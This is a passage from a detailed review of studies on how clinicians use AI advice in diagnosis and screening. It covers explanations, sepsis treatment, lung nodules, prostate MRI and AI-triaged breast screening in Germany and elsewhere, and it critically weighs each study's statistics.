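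Committing to a judgment first does not stop clinicians from double-counting evidence, either. In the chest X-ray experiment, some of the data showing double-counting came from radiologists who had read every X-ray before seeing the AI's score.

The table gives the average points for the right drug across all students, whatever their first answer.

| Form of advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explained | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explained |
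|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0 | 95.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7 | 91.7 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

Explanations made good advice more useful and bad advice more harmful. Because the AI was usually right, they improved accuracy by 3.3 points overall.

In Khanna and colleagues' study, when the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities gave the right drug more points than students who saw a single recommendation, perhaps because the AI's second choice was sometimes correct. This is a reason to show the AI's probabilities, even if an explanation undoes some of the benefit. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make explanations more dangerous, because explaining wrong advice led to a loss of 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 without, but the difference between those losses is within the margin of error.

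Explanations of wrong advice most hurt students who were more accurate but less confident than most, cutting their points for the right drug from 22.4 to 10.0. These students gained only 3.6 points from explanations of correct advice, so explanations left them slightly worse off overall. Less accurate but confident students gained 9.9 points overall.

That result complicates the idea of showing AI advice mainly to clinicians who are unsure. Some are unsure because they know little, while others have good judgment that a fluent argument can override. However, the researchers grouped students by their general confidence, not by their doubt about each case, and the differences between groups when the AI was wrong were not statistically significant.

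Khanna and colleagues also estimate that explaining every answer would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that explaining answers only to less accurate doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. Their model applies the students' results to an assumed 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year, at $11,000 per error. The stated inputs for the first policy multiply to about $180 billion, a hundred times the published figure. That mistake doesn't change the ranking of the policies, but the ranking assumes that doctors make diagnoses the same way students answer test questions about drugs.

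### Explanations that help, and explanations that persuade

In the skin experiment, written explanations had a similar effect on lay people. They raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Showing only the AI's answer and its confidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered it by 14.6 points, respectively. Physicians gained most from the answer without an explanation, though their results with and without an explanation were too close to distinguish.

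Other studies of specialists are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The explanations improved results for 34 of them and worsened results for 20.

The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were clearly more accurate than those without AI, by 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2).

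Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's mistakes, but their figures for wrong advice give this little support. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard answer. When GPT-4 listed alternative diagnoses, which is supposed to keep doctors open-minded, they adopted its wrong first choice 80.0% of the time.

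GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard answer), which could account for some of the gain. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The main results combine 20 cases of varying difficulty, so they do not show which kind of explanation is best when the AI or the radiologist is unsure.

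### Sepsis: poor advice that may have prompted better plans

Only one of these studies concentrates on doubtful cases, and it is about treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose from 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Five specialists had rated every option.

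"Doubtful" here means that the case was complex, with conflicting signs or several plausible treatments, not that the probability of disease was in the middle range. In an analysis of 6,928 past patients, the AI had done better than clinicians overall, but not among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

The experiment varied the type of advice but not its timing. Each physician got one of three types of advice and also treated one randomly chosen case without AI.

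| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of AI advice made the physicians significantly better than they were without it. A single recommendation came closest, and it was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less direct advice to leave physicians more room to think.

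Physicians often used a poor recommendation as a starting point. When the AI recommended a poor plan, 38.8% of physicians chose a neighbouring plan, one step away in either fluids or vasopressors, compared with 25.5% without AI, though this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.09). When the AI recommended a good plan, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%, and the difference between the two changes was statistically significant. Plans neighbouring a poor recommendation were also much more likely to be among the best than plans further away.

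The physicians chose the exact plan the AI recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without AI. This increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor, so they did not simply recognize and reject bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the AI made some physicians reconsider the case. Seven wrote that it had, including one who said it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

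A rule that hides advice whenever the AI is less accurate than the doctor would have hidden these recommendations, even though physicians who saw them did at least as well as those without AI. This result may not apply to diagnosis. A doctor who moves a treatment plan one step towards a poor recommendation can end up with a better plan than they started with, but a radiologist deciding whether a cancer is present can only answer yes or no.

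## Lung nodules and prostate MRI: evidence that AI can help in doubtful cases

A hospital that withholds AI from all doubtful cases may deny it to the patients who would benefit most. The review *Pulmonary nodules* (2026) argues that AI malignancy scores are most plausibly useful for intermediate-risk nodules, because clinicians and guidelines often differ on how to manage them. "Intermediate" here refers to the patient's chance of cancer, not the AI's score.

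### Why an indeterminate nodule is hard to manage

A lung nodule is indeterminate when a CT scan does not show clearly whether it is cancer. If the risk of cancer is between 5% and 65%, American guidelines suggest either a biopsy or a PET scan, which shows how quickly tissue takes up a radioactive sugar. Neither test is conclusive. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-assisted risk stratification of indeterminate pulmonary nodules*, Godfrey, Leech and colleagues (2026) assume from earlier research that 89% of cancers and 23% of benign nodules test positive on PET.

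For the 63-year-old woman with a 20% risk, a negative PET scan would lower the risk to about 3%, and her doctor could reasonably just monitor the nodule. A positive scan would raise it to about 49%, which is still intermediate. She would then probably need a biopsy, but a non-surgical biopsy gives a clear answer for only 56% of benign nodules, compared with 92% of cancers. Surgeons can get a definite diagnosis by removing the nodule, but an estimated 10–15% of these operations are for benign disease.

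An AI score is useful here if it moves patients out of the intermediate group in the right direction, before anyone operates.

### Twelve readers and 300 nodules

Kim, Oke and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT*, tested the Optellum score, the same product that gave the woman a 5. Six radiologists and six lung specialists read CT scans of 300 nodules, half of them cancers, without any clinical information. They assessed each nodule with and without the AI, estimating the risk of cancer and recommending no action, further CT scans or a diagnostic procedure.

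The readers' average AUC (ranking accuracy) rose from 0.82 to 0.89 with the AI. The table, calculated from the counts in a 2023 review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, shows how they sorted the nodules.

| | Risk below 5% | 5% to 65% | Above 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers, without AI | 5.9% | 41.5% | 52.6% |
| Cancers, with AI | 2.1% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
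| Benign nodules, without AI | 37.4% | 49.9% | 12.7% |
| Benign nodules, with AI | 42.3% | 47.7% | 10.1% |

The changes in the low-risk and high-risk groups were all improvements. Readers dismissed about a third as many cancers as before and rated more cancers as high-risk. The gains for benign nodules were smaller. Most of the doubt remained, since the share of all readings rated intermediate-risk fell only from 46% to 41%.

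The readers' agreement with one another about what to do next also rose, from 0.44 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study does not show whether more agreement leads to better treatment, because nobody in it treated a patient.

Earlier reader studies also found gains, some of them larger. In a 2021 study that the review covers, AI raised readers' specificity from 42% to 84% and their sensitivity from 82% to 89%. In another, from 2020, it raised specificity from 69% to 85% but lowered sensitivity from 70% to 65%.

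### What happens with real patients

The score performs much worse on nodules that doctors have already found difficult. Chen, Deppen and colleagues (2025), in *Radiomic 'Stress Test'*, applied it to 321 nodules that doctors at a specialist hospital had sent for biopsy, 61% of which were cancers. Its AUC was only 0.67, about the same as the 0.69 for the Mayo Clinic model, an established risk formula. The same score had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93 in broader groups of patients, according to *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review. Some drop is expected because doctors tend not to biopsy obviously harmless nodules, so the AI had fewer easy cases to rank.

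The score was still useful when the researchers combined it with the patient's age, the nodule's position and whether it had spiky edges, and the AUC rose to 0.75. The combined model correctly moved eight benign nodules from the intermediate group to the low-risk group and put no cancers there. If doctors had followed it, perhaps eight of the 125 patients with benign nodules would have avoided a biopsy.

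Three American clinics did invasive procedures on more patients after they adopted Optellum's software. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (Lee, Borah and colleagues, 2026) compared the same calendar months before and after the change. New patients rose from 138 to 232, and patients who had at least one invasive procedure rose from 61 to 100. Lung cancer diagnoses rose from 37 to 48, and the share of procedure patients who turned out to have benign disease rose from 25% to 35%, though either of these two increases could be due to chance.

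These figures are weak evidence about the score itself, because the software also searches radiology reports for patients with nodules and tracks their appointments. A clinic that finds more patients will do more biopsies even if nobody looks at the score. Optellum also helped design the study and analyse the data.

Randomised trials should give a better answer. *Assessing a biomarker platform for stratifying indeterminate pulmonary nodules* (Antic, Barón and colleagues, 2026) describes one that began enrolling in October 2024, with about 400 patients expected. All patients receive usual care, and half also receive the score. The main outcome is whether the first step was appropriate, meaning monitoring for a benign nodule and further tests or treatment for a cancer. A registry page hosted by Veeva lists a second randomised trial of the score, with Anil Vachani and Roger Kim, who both worked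 on the 2022 reader study, as contacts.

The case for AI looks weaker for people at low risk. In a randomised trial of people who chose to have a health check-up, radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of participants when they used AI and 32.6% when they did not, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation in Low-Dose CT Screening* (2026). Radiologists using AI also recommended more follow-up scans. Doctors diagnosed no lung cancers in either group during the reported follow-up.

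### Prostate MRI: radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Radiologists grade prostate MRI scans on a five-point scale called PI-RADS, where 1 means significant cancer is very unlikely and 5 means it is very likely. A grade of 3 is equivocal, and doctors often disagree about whether such a patient needs a biopsy. Results for grade 3 alone would be the best test of AI in doubtful prostate cases, but neither of the two studies below reports them separately.

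In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to say whether MRI scans showed clinically significant cancer. Biopsy results were the diagnostic standard. The AI answered yes or no and outlined any suspicious area, but did not show a probability.

In the first experiment, the radiologists diagnosed each scan, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In the second, at least 30 days later, they saw the AI's answer from the start. Before the second experiment, they also learned how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been in the first.

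| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second experiment, 100 scans | Not tested | 69.6% | 76.0% |

The two experiments shared 50 scans, which allow a fairer comparison of the workflows. On these scans, the radiologists were right 62.5% of the time alone, 65.7% when they saw the AI's answer after giving their own, and 64.7% when they saw it first and were given feedback. Telling them that the AI was more accurate than they were had no clear effect on their accuracy.

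The AI's lead is less certain than Chen and colleagues suggest. They put the margin of error on its 69.3% at about 4.5 percentage points either way, which would be right for 400 separate scans. The AI read 75 scans, so the margin should be about 10 points.

In the first experiment, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI in 181 of 600 readings. They switched to its answer in only 37 of these, and were right in 29. In the other 144, they kept their own answer and were right 44% of the time.

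Combining the radiologists' opinions was not consistently more accurate than using the AI alone. In the first experiment, a majority vote of the eight AI-assisted radiologists was right on 73.3% of scans, but that was only three more scans than the AI got right. The vote was slightly less accurate than the AI in the second experiment.

After the experiments, participants said the AI had been most useful in ambiguous cases, and some asked for a probability of cancer instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their impression is weak evidence, since clinicians in the knee MRI study were equally sure the AI had never misled them.

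*AI-assisted prostate cancer detection and localisation on biparametric MR by classifying radiologist-positives* (2024) comes closer to testing AI on doubtful patients. The researchers trained an AI only on scans that radiologists had already flagged as suspicious, so it had to learn what separates real cancers from false alarms. On one public data set, with sensitivity held at 80%, adding the AI raised specificity from 36.3% to 44.1%. That could mean that about eight more of every 100 men without significant cancer avoid a biopsy. However, flagged patients include obvious cancers as well as doubtful cases, and the study does not show how radiologists would respond to the AI's output.

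### When ignoring the AI is the bigger mistake

Under-reliance means not following correct advice, and it is the form automation neglect takes in a yes-or-no decision. A comparison with the knee MRI study shows that whether under-reliance does more harm than over-reliance depends on the setting.

| Per 1,000 readings | Knee MRI | Prostate MRI, first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, but clinician stayed wrong | 3 | 133 |
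| AI wrong, and clinician gave up a right answer | 17 | 13 |

The knee clinicians accepted nearly all of the AI's good advice, so most of the remaining harm came from following its bad advice. The prostate radiologists resisted both good and bad advice. Hiding the AI's answers can only reduce errors from following bad advice, which were a smaller problem for prostate scans than errors from rejecting good advice.

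The 133 errors were not all easy to avoid, however, because the radiologists also kept a right answer against wrong advice in 107 readings per 1,000. If they had always deferred to the AI, they would have corrected the 133 errors but made 107 new ones. Simply trusting the AI more would have gained them little, so they needed a way to tell when it was right and they were wrong.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, reached a similar conclusion about brain bleeds. They had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees from 10 countries read 50 head CT cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with its prediction, and with its prediction plus markings on the scan. Ignoring correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice, and was associated with high uncertainty. The markings reduced this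 under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on harder cases with a bleed.

A hospital that shows AI only to clinicians who are unsure may therefore find that they fail to use it.

*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) found the same imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, heart tracings and endoscopy. Ignoring good AI advice was more common and more harmful than accepting bad advice. Participants answered on their own before seeing the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by just 2 percentage points. Their rate of appropriate reliance was well below 50%.

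However, in *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study also led by Gaube, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether they believed it came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it.

Training may help with under-reliance. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Tutor?*, had 336 medical students in China judge whether 30 lung nodules were cancerous. Half of the students first attended a 25-minute workshop that used ten cases with the AI's annotations, and the other half attended one without the annotations. Half of each group then had the AI's help when judging the nodules.

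| Students who had AI help in the test | Rejected correct AI advice | Rejected wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workshop | 22.8% | 66.7% |
| Workshop with AI annotations | 15.5% | 65.5% |

The students who had trained with the AI accepted more of its good advice without accepting noticeably more of its bad advice. The prostate radiologists needed this kind of improvement, though experienced radiologists might respond differently to the training.

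In the same experiment, AI help without the AI workshop made students more accurate overall, but they caught a smaller share of the cancers. Only students who had both the AI help and the workshop caught a larger share.

### Why AI helped here and did harm elsewhere

The nodule studies conflict with the chest X-ray experiment partly because "intermediate" means different things in them. In the X-ray experiment, AI scores in the middle range made radiologists perform worse. The nodule studies classify patients by their risk of cancer, so an intermediate-risk patient can still get a very high or very low AI score, and those scores are the most likely to move the patient into the right risk group.

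An AI's "undetermined" range may differ from the guidelines' intermediate-risk range. Michelin, Labani and colleagues (2023), in *Potential added value of an AI software with prediction of malignancy*, tested a different nodule AI that labels scores from 50% to 75% "undetermined" and scores below 50% "most likely benign". That program would therefore label a score of 30% "most likely benign", although a 30% chance of cancer would put a patient well inside the guidelines' intermediate group.

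The nodule results are therefore strong evidence against withholding AI from all intermediate-risk patients, but only weak evidence against withholding middle-range scores. Kim and colleagues found an average gain across all scores, so middle-range scores could still have done harm, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment despite an average effect of zero. The prostate study doesn't answer the question either, because its radiologists never saw a score.

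Lee and colleagues note that all 12 readers in the nodule study became more accurate with AI. The AI's greater accuracy does not fully explain this improvement, because the AI in the chest X-ray experiment also outperformed most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

The information the AI adds to the reader's judgment may matter more. Optellum trained its score on scans from a large American screening trial, according to *Malignancy risk stratification for pulmonary nodules*. Doctors in that trial followed participants to find out who had cancer, so the AI could learn signs of cancer that radiologists overlook. The chest X-ray AI learned from labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, which makes it more likely to repeat what a radiologist already sees. This would explain why double-counting did less harm with nodules,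 but nobody has measured how much the AI's information overlaps with the reader's in either case.

The studies also measure accuracy differently. A biopsy can show whether a nodule or prostate lesion is cancer, while the chest X-ray experiment measured how closely radiologists' assessments matched those of a panel of other radiologists. If an AI detects something radiologists miss, a biopsy can confirm the finding, but comparison with a panel might count it as an error.

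### What withholding would have cost

The counts from the reader study imply that hiding the AI score for every nodule the 12 readers had rated between 5% and 65% risk on their own would have put about 106 fewer cancers per 1,000 in the high-risk group and 48 fewer benign nodules per 1,000 in the low-risk group. This estimate assumes that the AI only moved nodules between neighbouring groups.

For 1,000 patients like the 63-year-old woman, 200 of whom have cancer, that means about 21 cancers would stay in the intermediate group and 39 people with benign nodules would face further tests they could have avoided. These are net figures, and they assume that readers would behave the same way in a group with fewer cancers. In the first prostate experiment, hiding the AI's answers would have led to about 30 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 readings.

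Cancers left in the intermediate group are usually diagnosed later, not missed, so the effect on survival is smaller than one might expect from their number. Godfrey and colleagues, one of whom worked for Optellum, estimate that in a clinic where 65% of nodules are cancers, using the score adds 0.03 years of life (about 11 days) and $114 in costs per patient. By their standard, the score is not good value if fewer than 5% of nodules are cancers, or if clinicians working alone already rate more than 65% of cancers as high-risk.

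The 11-day estimate could be too low or too high. The model assumes that every cancer under monitoring eventually reaches a surgeon or an oncologist, although 50–60% of American patients with nodules found by chance do not get the recommended follow-up, according to Lee and colleagues. It also assumes that doctors act on the improved risk estimates. If they treat the score as the prostate radiologists treated their AI, they would ignore most of its advice, so hiding it would harm patients much less.

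## German breast screening: AI that is silent on the middle group

The knee MRI rule was only simulated, but since 2021 radiologists in German breast screening have used AI that withholds some of its predictions. The AI tags the least suspicious exams as normal and can raise an alert about the most suspicious ones. It gives no prediction for the exams in between, about four in ten of the total.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of this system. PRAIM covered 463,094 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists who used the AI found more cancers without recalling more women for further tests. But no radiologist saw a prediction for the middle exams, so PRAIM can't show whether hiding those predictions helped.

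### How the workflow runs

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images from each exam. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. For every 1,000 women in PRAIM, radiologists took about 118 exams to a conference and recalled 42 women. About 10 of the 42 had a biopsy, and 6 had breast cancer.

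The AI comes from the Berlin company Vara. One of its models, tuned to miss very few cancers, picks out the normal exams. Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, picks out the highly suspicious ones.

| AI's assessment | Share of exams | What the radiologist sees | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsuspicious | 56.7% | A "normal" tag in the worklist, before she opens the exam | 16 seconds |
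| In between | 41.7% | No prediction | 30 seconds |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | An alert, but only if she calls the exam normal | 99 seconds |

The alert marks the suspicious area and asks the radiologist to reconsider, and she can reject it.

The AI's score defines the middle group. Vara set its cut-offs so that the AI would tag about 60% of exams as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, which would leave nearly 40% in the middle. That is a much larger share than in the knee study, where the rule hid the AI's answer on 8% of scans. The women in the middle group are not intermediate-risk patients in the way that the woman with the lung nodule is, because even if every cancer found outside the "normal" group had been in the middle group, only about 1.5% of the women in it would have had cancer.

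### The simulation behind the design

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed this arrangement, called decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. They simulated it on past exams from the German programme, using the AI's decision where it was confident and a radiologist's original decision for all other exams. The table gives the results from two screening sites whose exams were not used to develop the AI.

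| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI, on every exam | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI where confident, radiologist elsewhere | 89.8% | 94.3% |

An AI that was less accurate than a radiologist overall could still improve screening results if it classified only some of the exams. Its AUC (ranking accuracy) was 0.951 on all exams but 0.982 on those it classified with high confidence.

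The two cut-offs have opposite effects, as Vara's *Decision Referral* explains. Radiologists who follow the normal tags can miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms, while following the alerts can help them find more cancers but also raise more false alarms. A screening programme can adjust this balance. One setting that Leibig and colleagues tried gave a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 91.0%, and another gave 86.8% and 95.9%.

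The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every tag and every alert. It also never compared hiding the AI's middle-range predictions with showing them, because the radiologists had made their decisions without AI. Leibig and colleagues chose to hide these predictions to avoid "potentially misleading bias", and the chest X-ray experiment suggests this worry was reasonable. Vara paid for the simulation and employed four of its six authors, and the PRAIM team also included Vara staff.

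### More cancers found, with no more recalls

PRAIM studied radiologists making decisions about real patients instead of a simulated reader. For the main results, Eisemann and colleagues compared 260,739 women in the AI group with 201,079 in the control group, adjusting for differences between the groups.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
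| Recalls per 1,000 women | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |
| Biopsies per 1,000 women | 10.4 | 9.6 | +8.2% (−0.4 to 17.6) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% | +3.0 points (1.5 to 4.6) |
| Biopsied women who had cancer | 64.5% | 59.2% | +5.3 points (1.3 to 9.4) |

The last two rows are positive predictive values, the share of positive results that are correct. With AI, radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and a larger share of the women they recalled had cancer.

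Much of the gain probably came from the alerts. This is what happened to the highly suspicious exams in the AI group:

| Step | Exams |
|---|---|
| AI rated the exam highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, compared with 100% in the simulation. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with a total adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be too strong, since each alert follows one radiologist's judgment and the second radiologist could have caught some of them.

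The reading times are weaker evidence of a benefit. Radiologists averaged 39 seconds on exams tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, but the researchers could measure times only in the AI group. Exams that the AI tags as normal are probably quick to read even without the tag.

### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM was not a randomised trial. For each exam, the two radiologists independently chose between Vara's viewer, which showed the AI's output, and their usual software. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of them submitted the report through Vara's viewer. For 59% of exams in the AI group, only one radiologist did so, and the other read the exam without AI.

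The choice of viewer also affected which exams ended up in each group. The normal tags were already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer before switching to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images together for much of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group, and a simple comparison would have been biased against the AI.

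Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. The new method adjusted for which radiologists read the exam and whether the AI had tagged it normal. It gave most weight to radiologists who used both kinds of software for similar exams.

Before adjustment, the gap in cancer detection was much smaller. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. They also recalled more women with AI (44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4), and a slightly smaller share of those women had cancer (14.5% compared with 15.6%). Presumably the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to recall more women.

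Several checks support the adjusted result. Adding the woman's age, breast density and screening history to the model left the 17.6% gain unchanged. A placebo analysis, in which the true effect should have been zero, gave an estimate of 0.8%. But its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so it could not have detected a moderate bias.

The method may also miss some bias, because it treats all exams without a normal tag alike. The AI rated 3.7% of those exams as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If that difference remained after the adjustment for radiologists, it would make the AI look somewhat better than it is.

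### How much the silence could have contributed

Radiologists in the two groups had almost the same information on middle exams, because neither Vara's viewer nor the ordinary software showed a prediction. The gain in the AI group must therefore have come mainly from the alerts and the normal tags. Withholding predictions on middle exams could have contributed indirectly, for example if radiologists used the time they saved on tagged exams to read the others more carefully, but PRAIM did not measure that.

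To find out whether hiding the AI's score on exams in the middle group is better than showing it, a screening programme would have to show the score on some of these exams, chosen at random, and hide it on the rest. Showing the scores might have made radiologists perform worse, as it did in the chest X-ray experiment, or it might have helped them find more cancers, as the Optellum score helped readers sort lung nodules.

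The AI was not fully withheld from the middle group either, because a missing tag gives the radiologist information, as a hidden score does. Across both groups, radiologists found cancer in 14 of every 1,000 women whose exams had no tag, compared with 0.2 of every 1,000 whose exams had one. A woman whose exam has no tag is therefore more than twice as likely as average to have a cancer found, since the average is 6 per 1,000. If the radiologist then calls the exam normal and no alert appears, the radiologist also learns that the AI did not rate it highly suspicious.

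Some radiologists in the control group had this information too, because they had seen the worklist before switching software. PRAIM is therefore not a clean comparison between AI and no AI, even for exams on which the AI gave no prediction.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments when an AI withheld its answer on one disease. The total number of cancers found in PRAIM shows no sign of similar harm, but the gain from alerts could hide a small loss in the middle group.

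### An estimate for leaving the normal exams unread

Radiologists in PRAIM read every exam, including those the AI tagged as normal. After the study, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the outcome if nobody had read the tagged exams. They reclassified each one as normal, which removed any resulting recall or cancer diagnosis from the results.

The number of exams to read would fall by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, cancer detection would still be 16.7% higher (4.9% to 29.9%) and recalls would be 15.0% lower (11.2% to 18.6%). Detection would change little because radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged exams in the AI group.

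Across both groups, radiologists recalled 3,067 women despite a normal tag, and 45 of them had cancer. Leaving these exams unread would spare about 67 women a needless recall for each cancer missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless recall, and on what radiologists would do with the time saved.

The estimate also counts only the cancers that radiologists found, and the tag may have made them less careful. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams in the AI group and 0.23 in the control group. There were only 45 of these cancers, so the difference could be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their software. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the tagged women in the AI group, which would be unexpected if they were simply trusting the tag.

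The estimate also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they saw only the more suspicious exams, but they might not. In a trial that actually left low-risk exams to the AI and gave radiologists AI support on the rest, recalls rose by 14.8%, according to France's Institut national du cancer.

In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for AI that reports clearly normal screening exams without a radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode. Even so, Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* presents PRAIM as proof that AI can safely act as an independent reader, a role it never had in the study. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the certified system monitors performance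 at each site and returns the site to full human reading if performance moves outside set limits.

### Interval cancers

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping more women, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women in PRAIM, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some DCIS becomes invasive. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

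Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening misses dangerous disease. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define them as primary breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If the extra cancers in PRAIM would soon have caused symptoms, the AI group should later have fewer interval cancers. If the number stays the same, more of the extra cancers may have been harmless, although some might have turned up at the next screening.

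Data on interval cancers would also show how many cancers the AI and the radiologists both missed among the tagged exams, and whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 of the alerts. The simulation could not measure any of this because its data included only cancers found by screening.

Eisemann and colleagues planned to answer these questions after two to three years of follow-up, but they do not appear to have published the results by early December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, where the AI's score determines how many radiologists read an exam. Interval cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

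## Dutch, Swedish and Spanish breast screening: human readers assigned by AI score

In PRAIM, two radiologists read every exam, whatever the AI predicted. Researchers in the Netherlands, Sweden and Spain have tested rules under which the AI's output determines how many people read an exam.

| AI's assessment | Dutch rule | Swedish rule | Spanish rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer very unlikely | AI alone | One radiologist with AI | AI alone |
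| In between | Two radiologists without AI | One radiologist with AI | Two radiologists with AI |
| Cancer very likely | AI alone | Two radiologists with AI | Two radiologists with AI |

The Dutch and Swedish rules differ most on the most suspicious exams. Under the Dutch rule, the AI recalls those women by itself, while under the Swedish rule their exams get the most human attention.

### The Dutch simulation: radiologists read what the AI is unsure about

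Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025) tested the Dutch rule in *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, using 41,469 exams from the national screening programme from 2003 to 2018. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that these included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. Two radiologists had already read each exam without this AI, so the study simulated the rule by combining the AI's decisions on some exams with the radiologists' earlier decisions on the others.

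The AI gave each exam a malignancy score from 1 to 100. Verboom argues that this score is not always a good guide to how certain the AI is, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* describes eight measures of uncertainty that her team compared. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, in which the software assesses the same image repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. If the answers vary widely, the AI is unsure. Others used only the probability the AI gave. The team calculated the measures either for the most suspicious region of the breast or for all suspicious regions.

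Three of the eight measures allowed the AI to take over some exams without worsening the overall results. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. If p is the probability that the region is malignant,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

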